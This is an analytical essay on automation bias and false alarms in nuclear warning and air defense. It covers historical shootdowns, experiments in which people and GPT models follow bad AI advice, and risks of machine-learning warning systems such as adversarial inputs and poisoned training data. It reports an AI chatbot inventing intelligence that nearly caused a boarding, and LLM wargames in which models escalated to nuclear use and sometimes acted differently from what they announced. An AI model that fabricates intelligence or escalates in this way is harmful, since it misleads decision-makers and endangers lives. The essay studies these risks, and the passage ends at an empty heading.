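Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* that extra checks and backups can make a dangerous system less safe. They make it more complicated, so its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. They can also hide faults, and people may become careless because they expect another check to catch their mistakes.

The false warnings of June 1980 came from a message meant to reveal broken lines. The new PAVE PAWS radar, which replaced an unreliable one at Mount Hebo, also caused a false alarm while technicians were testing it.

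But other backups worked. The direct sensor feeds didn't pass through the equipment that failed in 1979 and 1980, so they exposed the false warnings. SAC's lines in 1961, by contrast, only seemed to be independent. The record therefore supports Sagan's warning about complexity, but it isn't a reason to remove backups that are truly independent.

Sagan also argued that organizations learn poorly from near misses because their leaders want to avoid blame, secrecy keeps outsiders from investigating, and a lucky escape can look like proof that the system works. Brown's assurance to Carter that no irreversible action would follow reflects some of this, since he also accepted, according to Time's summary of the memo, that the automated warnings might occasionally mislead.

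NORAD had mixed success in learning from its false alarms. Its officers got the separate test computer they had asked for only after the November 1979 alarm, and its first fixes didn't prevent more false alarms in March and June 1980. The later repairs were much better, and there is no public record of either fault causing another alarm. NORAD fixed individual faults well once it had found their causes, but the Pentagon was very slow to replace the computers that GAO had criticized since 1978.

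No known false alarm has led anyone to launch a missile, which is the strongest evidence in favor of the system's layers of checks. In two cases, however, the checks would have finished too late if the missile had been real. The Moorestown crew found their mistake in 1962 only after the predicted impact time had passed. In October 1979, the predicted impact time was passing while the Pentagon duty officer was still deciding whom to call.

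The early layers of checks stopped the American false alarms before the later layers were needed. A layered system is meant to work this way, but as a result the later layers are largely untested. No recent figures are public, so it is unclear whether the early layers have improved.

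## Do people overrule a machine that wrongly reports an attack?

No known nuclear false alarm has led to a launch, but some air defense crews have fired after a false report of an attack. A ship or missile battery can do far less harm than a nuclear arsenal, but its crew also has only minutes to decide whether an approaching object is a threat.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favor of one's own judgment, even when the machine is more reliable.

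### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results to the crew. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis tracked the airliner correctly and showed it climbing the whole way. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

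The crew first misidentified the airliner. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment on an aircraft answers a radio query with a code. One operator briefly picked up a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment querying the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off from the airport there, which civilian and military aircraft shared. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

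When the airliner was less than 15 nautical miles away, another operator began calling out that it was losing altitude, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Several crew members later remembered altitudes far lower than Aegis had recorded.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
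| 10 nautical miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 nautical miles, when the first missile hit | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Some of the crew's memories of a descent probably came from after the missiles hit. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, and investigators concluded that one crew member's memory of that altitude dated from then. But the reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, so the memories can't all have come from after the hit.

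Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The airliner had also taken off 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable.

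The crew didn't check the spoken reports against the data. A readout in front of the captain's adviser on air threats showed the airliner climbing, but he trusted his colleagues and didn't look. The captain, Will Rogers, was watching large screens that couldn't show changes in altitude, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would pass far enough from his own ship.

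The investigation found no negligence and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. It also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's data. The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered any warnings.

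The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

The investigation doesn't support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that the shootdown was a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. Crowe wrote that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and that this was a matter for human judgment. The crew did misreport correct data, but Aegis hadn't given them a correct identification to reject.

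### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war, 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The battery's software had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew thought they were the target.

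The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software's criteria were too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so a Tornado descending to land met the criteria. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The battery had never loaded the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all the coalition's aircraft used.

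The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognize a false alarm.

A better link to other units might have stopped the crew from firing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider view of the airspace.

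On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). A review by the Defense Science Board (2005) indicates that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Board criticized the system's largely automatic operation, its weak links to other units and its poor friend-or-foe identification (IFF), which had already failed in many exercises.

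Real targets were also rare. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The units shot down only about 1 friendly flight in 20,000, but two of the eleven targets in the review's summary, or 18%, were friendly. Missile warnings have the same base-rate problem.

The review judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine Iraqi missiles, and probably the ninth, and that defending against a heavy missile attack would require this kind of automatic operation. It still recommended giving operators more control. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing had already recommended running Patriot manually and keeping batteries from operating on their own.

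The Tornado's destruction is often cited as an example of automation bias, but the crew were following their training and their rules of engagement. Kahn and colleagues place the main fault with the organization when its procedures tell operators to trust a system more than the system's accuracy justifies.

### Flight PS752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defense unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

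Iran's investigators said that the crew had failed to realign the radar after the unit moved. DW's *Iran* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees, while Canadian investigators later cited 105. With an error that large, an airliner due west of the unit would seem to be almost due north or south. The operator therefore didn't recognize it as a flight the military had cleared for takeoff.

The Iranian operator who shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane had reported the target to his command as a threat but got no reply, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). He fired anyway. Under the rules, silence meant he did not have permission, but nothing physically stopped him.

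The operator received no answer from people who could have checked the target against civilian flight data. The Canadian report's chapter *Command and Control Failures* notes that, by Iran's own account, a military coordination center had this data for Flight PS752. Canada's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* also argues that the operator's immediate commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment. CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned* reported that Canada's investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

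Iran's explanation is still unproven. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called it plausible but said Iran had supplied no evidence for it. Iran's report also didn't explain how the misalignment happened or why communication with the command failed.

### An experiment based on Petrov's position

An experiment can show how a machine's advice affects people's decisions by giving some people the advice and withholding it from others. Investigators of a shootdown can't make this comparison, because they can't know whether the crew would have held their fire without the advice.

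Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarizes an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. In each crisis, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

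Some participants also received a risk assessment written by Tao, which they believed came from an AI. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

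The reliable AI therefore raised the launch rate by 22.6 percentage points, to more than three times the rate without it. The percentages fit 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44, which matches the total of 113 participants. Because these groups are small, a 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 5 to 41 points. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is very uncertain.

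The participants' own risk estimates suggest how the AI changed their decisions. Across all the crises, they tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy launch above about 61%. The AI's estimate of 67% was just above this level, so anyone who accepted it would probably have launched. Because the AI gave a recommendation as well as an estimate, the experiment can't separate their effects.

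Participants had some reason to follow the AI. They had seen it do well four times in a row, which would happen only 1 time in 16 with a tool that was right half the time. But they knew that it had used the same 25 indicators they could read themselves, so it had no extra evidence of an attack. The study had no group that received the same advice from a human expert. People might have deferred to an expert just as often, in which case the problem would be deference in general rather than automation bias.

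Tao also gave the test to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each per condition. Without the AI's advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After the reliable AI recommended a strike, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason to doubt that a second AI would catch the first one's mistake after seeing its answer.

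### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In a 2022 survey published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could change their answer after hearing from an AI or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues later wrote that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

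Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had been to university. Each person judged ten aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that its source had been extensively tested, and others read that the testing was still under way.

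The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds analyzed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analyzed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

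The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The third row gives higher figures than the second because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right.

The last row probably overstates how often the two groups rejected good advice, which it puts at almost half the time. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI recommended. A cadet who was already right had nothing to change, yet the study would have counted this as algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust, but the problem seems larger.

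The result for automation bias is stronger, although its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may have helped. The cadets were also much better at the task. Members of the public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to rely on an adviser. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. But the cadets all attended one academy and took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more common.

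### What makes people defer or resist?

Experience has the clearest effect in these studies. After one visible failure, Tao's participants returned to the launch rate of people without an AI. Petrov also knew from experience that his system could be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a warning system could therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. Practice with simulated failures might help, and the Patriot crew had received little such training.

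Trust also matters, but general enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to predict who will follow bad advice. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and more likely to think it had many useful applications, but they were also more worried about its dangers and more doubtful that it was more accurate than people. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively as when testing was unfinished, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

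Trust in colleagues can be just as dangerous. On the USS Vincennes, the captain's adviser accepted a false report from people he knew and ignored a correct readout. The missile operator who shot down Flight PS752, by contrast, had only a misaligned radar, and nobody answered him. A second person or machine helps only if it provides independent evidence and somebody considers that evidence.

Time pressure was severe in the two cases with detailed timings, the Vincennes and the Tornado. Neither experiment isolated its effect, because all of Tao's participants had the same time limit, and Kahn and colleagues changed the difficulty of the images as well as the time. The Tornado case suggests that extra time is most useful when new evidence will arrive, since the aircraft's path was about to change. In a nuclear alarm, that evidence could come from radar.

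Neither experiment tested accountability, meaning whether people expect to answer for their decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make officers reluctant to fire. Military rules can reverse this. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy reminded its captains that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers therefore had reason to fear blame for waiting too long. SAC's orders to react to any sign of an attack had a similar effect in June 1980.

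Displays can also leave out information that would make people doubt a warning. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile but could not see how loosely the Tornado fitted the criteria for one. Rogers's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended adding this, which would have let Rogers check the spoken reports at a glance.

Adding an explanation may not be enough. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Designs that make people check the output for themselves work better.

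### Would duty officers behave the same way?

Participants in both experiments knew their decisions could not start a real war or sink a real ship. Among Tao's participants, 68% said they had no significant relevant expertise, and even without an AI, 8.8% of them launched a nuclear strike when the indicators suggested little danger. A real president would probably be more careful. The cadets will become Army officers, but they were students taking a 12-minute survey for very little course credit.

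Real conditions could also make automation bias worse. An officer may have worked with a system for years without seeing it fail, while Tao's participants used theirs only four times before the test. A real system might also combine thousands of readings, too many for anyone to check in a few minutes.

The experiments measured only one kind of automation bias, following a false report. People can also fail to act because a machine has given no warning, which in a warning system would mean missing a real attack. Algorithm aversion could cause the same mistake if officers dismissed a correct warning, so training people to distrust every alarm isn't a complete solution.

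The real cases aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often people overrule a machine. Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and PS752 are famous because the crews fired. An air defense crew that correctly ignores a false target may leave no public record. The nuclear cases are biased toward restraint, because a false alarm that ended in nuclear war might have left no archive to study.

The people in these cases also had different jobs. The crews in the Gulf, Kuwait and Iran could fire their own weapons, while Petrov and the officers at NORAD could only pass on an assessment. So the fact that no nuclear launch followed doesn't show that warning officers are better at overruling a machine than air defense crews are. The number of false targets that Patriot crews rejected in 2003 would be a more useful comparison, but the Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't include it.

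## What changes when AI interprets the warning data?

The machines behind the nuclear false alarms and the shootdowns followed rules that programmers had written. Many newer systems learn their rules from examples instead. Engineers give a machine-learning model a large set of labeled readings, such as infrared images marked "missile" or "background", and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn to predict text in a similar way.

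A learned classifier could sort satellite and radar readings. A language model is more likely to summarize intelligence, which affects whether leaders expect an attack.

### What is publicly known in late 2026?

No government seems to have publicly confirmed that its nuclear warning system uses machine learning to decide which readings count as missiles. The evidence for AI use in ordinary military intelligence is much stronger.

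The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a more specialized tool, the Maven Smart System, which searches data from satellites, drones and social media for people and objects of interest. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during strikes on Iran.

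There is less evidence about nuclear forces. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo "hinted" at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. That use could be anything from office work at a nuclear command to analyzing missile tracks. The Pentagon had also called for Anthropic's technology to be removed within six months, so any such use may have ended.

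Official plans go further than confirmed use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" military that covers decision support from campaign planning to the final steps of an attack (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). China's military has similar interests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, looking for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the military wanted to buy, which may be quite different from what it received.

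Applying these facts to nuclear warning requires a small inference. In Blair's account of NORAD's procedures, strategic intelligence counted about as much as a satellite or radar report. If that is still roughly true, an intelligence report written with AI could affect a nuclear warning even if no AI processed the sensor data.

| Use of AI | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| General office and intelligence work in the US military | Confirmed by the Pentagon |
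| Finding and assessing targets in the war with Iran | Reported by journalists and researchers |
| Wider decision support in the United States and China | Stated in official plans and purchase requests |
| Some role in US nuclear weapons or missile defense | Hinted at in one memo |
| Classifying launches for nuclear warning | Not confirmed |
| Influencing nuclear warning through intelligence reports | Inferred |

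### What could AI do better?

A learned classifier can pick up patterns that its designers never thought of. Thule's designers forgot about the moon, but a model trained on a few months of the radar's recordings, with the moon's echoes labeled as harmless, could have learned to ignore them. This works only if the recordings include the harmless cause. A classifier would have helped less at Serpukhov-15, where the system was new and the alignment behind the alarm was rare.

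Software can also check a reading against far more information than an officer could in five minutes, including a catalog of objects in orbit, the sun's position and every published launch notice. Norway's notice of its January 1995 rocket launch probably never reached the Russian radar crew, and an automatic search might have found it in seconds. Much of this needs only an ordinary database, though a language model could help with notices written as free text in several languages.

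Faster checking would help most with alarms about submarine-launched missiles. Using Barrett and colleagues' most likely values, there is a 40% chance that time runs out before officers resolve such an alarm. If software halved the average time officers need, the same formula would put that chance at about 16%.

But software can't shorten most of the wait for radar confirmation, which in Blair's schedule is the time the missile takes to travel far enough to rise over the horizon. Officials may also use any minutes they save to act sooner. According to nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a repost of a CNN article, the military is adopting AI so quickly because it speeds up battlefield decisions.

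The benefit of better filtering depends on which false alarms it removes. In the earlier example, a confirmed alarm had only a 0.9% chance of being real, mainly because 100 of the century's 10,000 false alarms fooled both sensors. Suppose a classifier removes 9,000 of the false alarms but none of those 100. The chance rises only to about 1%. If it removed the 100 as well, the chance would be about 50%. The classifier's value therefore depends almost entirely on how it handles the false alarms that fool both sensors, which are the hardest to classify and have the fewest examples to learn from.

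### Training on attacks that never happened

Companies and governments launch hundreds of space rockets a year, militaries test missiles, and recent wars have added many launches of shorter-range missiles. Recordings of harmless backgrounds are even more plentiful. But nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to simulate one.

If a simulator gets the timing of the launches in an attack wrong, or leaves out the jamming that would come with them, a model trained on its data learns those mistakes. Testing may not reveal the problem, because engineers have no real attacks to test the model on. It can score almost perfectly on new data from the same simulator and still fail on a real attack.

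Using AI to interpret warning data could make an error like the one in November 1979 harder to catch. NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack, and a model trained on simulations would probably have identified it as an attack with great confidence, perhaps more than it would have for a real one. Closer study of the false data might therefore only have convinced the officers that the attack was real. They needed the direct sensor feeds to find the error.

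The mix of training examples can also make a model's percentages misleading. If only one example in a million came from an attack, a model could be right 99.9999% of the time by never reporting one. Engineers therefore often use many more attacks than would occur in reality. If they use equal numbers of attacks and harmless readings, the model's percentages assume that half of all readings come from attacks. The correction is:

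real odds = model's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attack and non-attack readings reports a 99.9% chance of an attack, or odds of 999 to 1. If only one reading in a million really comes from an attack, the correct odds are 999 / 1,000,000, or about 1 to 1,000, so the alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. Making this correction requires the base rate of attacks, which nobody can measure.

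### Why an unfamiliar object can get a confident label

Many classifiers give each category a score, which is higher when the reading fits that category better. They then turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. With scores a for "missile", b for "satellite" and c for "background", the formula is:

chance of "missile" = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

A typical missile might score 10 for "missile", 5 for "satellite" and 4 for "background", which the formula converts to a 99.1% chance of a missile. An unfamiliar object that fits all three categories badly might score 1, −4 and −5. The formula again gives a 99.1% chance of a missile, because it uses only the differences between the scores. The percentages must add up to 100%, so the formula divides the full 100% among the three categories even when a reading belongs to none of them.

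Hand-written classifiers had a similar weakness, but a learned model is harder to repair. Soviet engineers could look for the rule that had let reflected sunlight pass as a missile launch. In a large model, the same mistake may depend on millions of numbers, none of which means much by itself.

Engineers can add a separate test that flags readings unlike anything in the training data. But a real nuclear attack would also be unlike anything in that data except the simulations. Officers might miss an attack if they treat every flagged reading as harmless, and treating every one as a threat would again produce false alarms. The flag is still useful because officers who see it know to ignore the model's percentage and look at the sensors.

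### Inputs designed to mislead

An attacker who knows how a classifier works can design an input to get the wrong label. Many small changes can be enough. A simple model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results to get the score for "missile". Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. With only two categories, that would raise the probability the model gives to "missile" from 50% to 99.3%.

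It's much harder to do this to a warning satellite. An attacker outside the system can't set individual pixels, and would have to put something in the sensor's view that has the right effect from thousands of kilometers away, through clouds and moving air. An attacker inside the system could change the pixels, but could probably also send a false warning directly.

The market for deception is more advanced on the battlefield. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese companies that sell smoke generators, devices that imitate a vehicle's radar or heat signature, and full-size inflatable decoys with moving parts. Some are meant to make AI-enabled surveillance lock on to the wrong target. Electronic jamming can also fill the spectrum with false signals to use up an enemy's limited computing power. None of this is evidence that anyone could forge a nuclear attack, because a missile plume is far harder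 to fake than a truck.

Hiding a real launch may be more attractive than faking one, because a country planning a first strike would benefit if the other side's classifier labeled the incoming missiles as background.

An adversary also has some control over the training data, because a learned model, like the American system of 1980, would need recordings of the adversary's missile plumes. The adversary could, in principle, test its missiles in a way that trained the model on the wrong signature. There is no known case of this, and it would be expensive, since missile tests also have to show that the missiles work.

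### One score from several sensors

Combining sensor readings into one number can discard the information that officers used to recognize past false alarms. A standard method starts with the odds of an attack before any reading arrives, then multiplies them by a factor for each sensor. The factor is how many times more likely that sensor's reading would be during an attack than without one.

| | Infrared factor | Radar factor | Combined factor |
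|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors give moderate evidence of an attack | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Infrared strongly indicates an attack, but radar detects nothing | 10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |

An officer who sees only the combined factor can't tell whether the sensors agree or conflict. If they agree, the natural response is to keep tracking. If they conflict, one of them is probably wrong, and the officer should find out which before anybody acts.

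Dual phenomenology requires two different types of sensor to detect an attack, so a strong reading from one can't make up for the other detecting nothing. It can if the system instead multiplies the odds of an attack by a factor for each sensor's reading. An overconfident classifier might produce an infrared factor of 10,000 from sunlight on a cloud.

If every command post used the same model and data, officers would also lose the clue that helped them in June 1980, when their displays disagreed.

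### How a chatbot's answer nearly led to a boarding

Language models can also fail by inventing facts. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what is likely to follow the question, any documents it has received and the text so far. This favors plausible text but doesn't guarantee that a statement matches a document. The model also writes false statements as fluently as true ones.

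According to CNN, a false intelligence report produced with AI nearly led to a confrontation between the US and China (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

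An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to the story as reproduced by nuclear-news, it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

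The format seems to be a large part of what made it misleading. Military officials trust standard intelligence reports because they expect an analyst to have weighed the evidence, and Schuler notes that the familiar layout made this report look like conventional work. Similarly, the false missile counts of June 1980 spread because they arrived in the format of a real warning.

The military then prepared to intercept the ship, according to four people familiar with the episode. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding.

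CNN didn't report what made the officials look again. If a routine check required it, the system worked, though very late. If somebody became suspicious, the next report might go unchallenged.

CNN's four sources are all unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. Later articles rely on CNN's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Some make the story more dramatic. For example, TechRadar's headline has the false report placing "nuclear arms" on the ship, but CNN wrote only of components.

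One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The second claim is that person's judgment. A boarding would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but war would have required further decisions in Beijing and Washington. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so it's impossible to say whether the chatbot invented the nuclear connection or misread an ambiguous item that might have confused a person too.

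Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and the chatbot probably did that in 2026, while also reducing the work needed to make a weak conclusion look finished.

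The conditions that allowed the error also seem common. Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for checking the results. One source said other AI tools in the intelligence agencies had also invented information. Several sources said young analysts were more likely to trust the tools uncritically, which fits research cited by Defense One (2026) on people accepting a language model's judgment even when they know it's wrong.

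The ship was not part of a nuclear warning, and the officials had time to read the evidence behind the report. Officers handling a missile alarm would have only minutes. If a similar report claimed that Chinese missile crews were preparing to fire, and a satellite alarm came the next day, the officers might treat the report as a second sign of attack, and nobody would have time to trace it back to a chatbot.

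### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. The most detailed recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Each model led one of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

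The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or raised their nuclear alert, which isn't the same as using nuclear weapons. The percentages in the table are consistent with each model appearing 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so the 7% and 14% in the last column represent one and two cases.

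Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorized act. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these wars as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main results attribute them to the accident rule. The accidents led to all-out war because GPT-5.2 was already near the top of the escalation ladder, having chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

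No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. This fits two earlier studies that Payne summarizes. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

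These results are weak evidence about warning systems because the models were playing to win a game, not interpreting sensor data or judging whether an alarm was false. The game gave them a rival, territory to fight over and a description of their leader's personality, and every game produced a winner. The models may also have learned from novels and strategy books that stories about nuclear crises escalate. There were only 21 games, and newer models had replaced all three tested models by late 2026.

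The effect of deadlines is more relevant, because a missile alarm comes with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight of its appearances in games with a time limit. The games with time limits also had different scenarios, so Payne couldn't completely separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Still, somebody who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it was unusually cautious.

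## What should be required of AI in a warning system?

AI may soon help decide which sensor readings look like missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile. Agahi doesn't report whether the Space Force has adopted it.

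Researchers and lawmakers have proposed safeguards for this kind of software, and past false alarms suggest a few more. Each safeguard can be judged by whether it would have helped during one of those alarms.

### Evidence that bypasses the AI

Officers should be able to see the raw sensor data as well as the AI's interpretation of it. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that decision-makers should never rely on AI alone and should always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources. In November 1979, officers used direct sensor feeds to establish that the attack on NORAD's displays was simulated. But nobody could check every reading in a modern system within minutes, so officers would need a short display of basic facts, such as which satellites and radars had detected anything, and they would need practice in reading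 it.

At least one of the paths that confirm an attack should also work without AI. If AI classifies the satellite readings, for example, the ground radars could keep using older software. In September 1983, a separate radar path would have been more useful to Petrov's superiors than to Petrov, who made his judgment before Soviet radars could have detected real missiles.

Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This protects against bad training data, but it is a weaker check than a separate radar because every algorithm may receive the same misleading signal. For example, sunlight reflected by clouds would have reached all the algorithms connected to the Soviet satellite. Higgins adds that warning systems should still work if the AI fails. That would require crews to keep practicing without it.

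### Labels and displays

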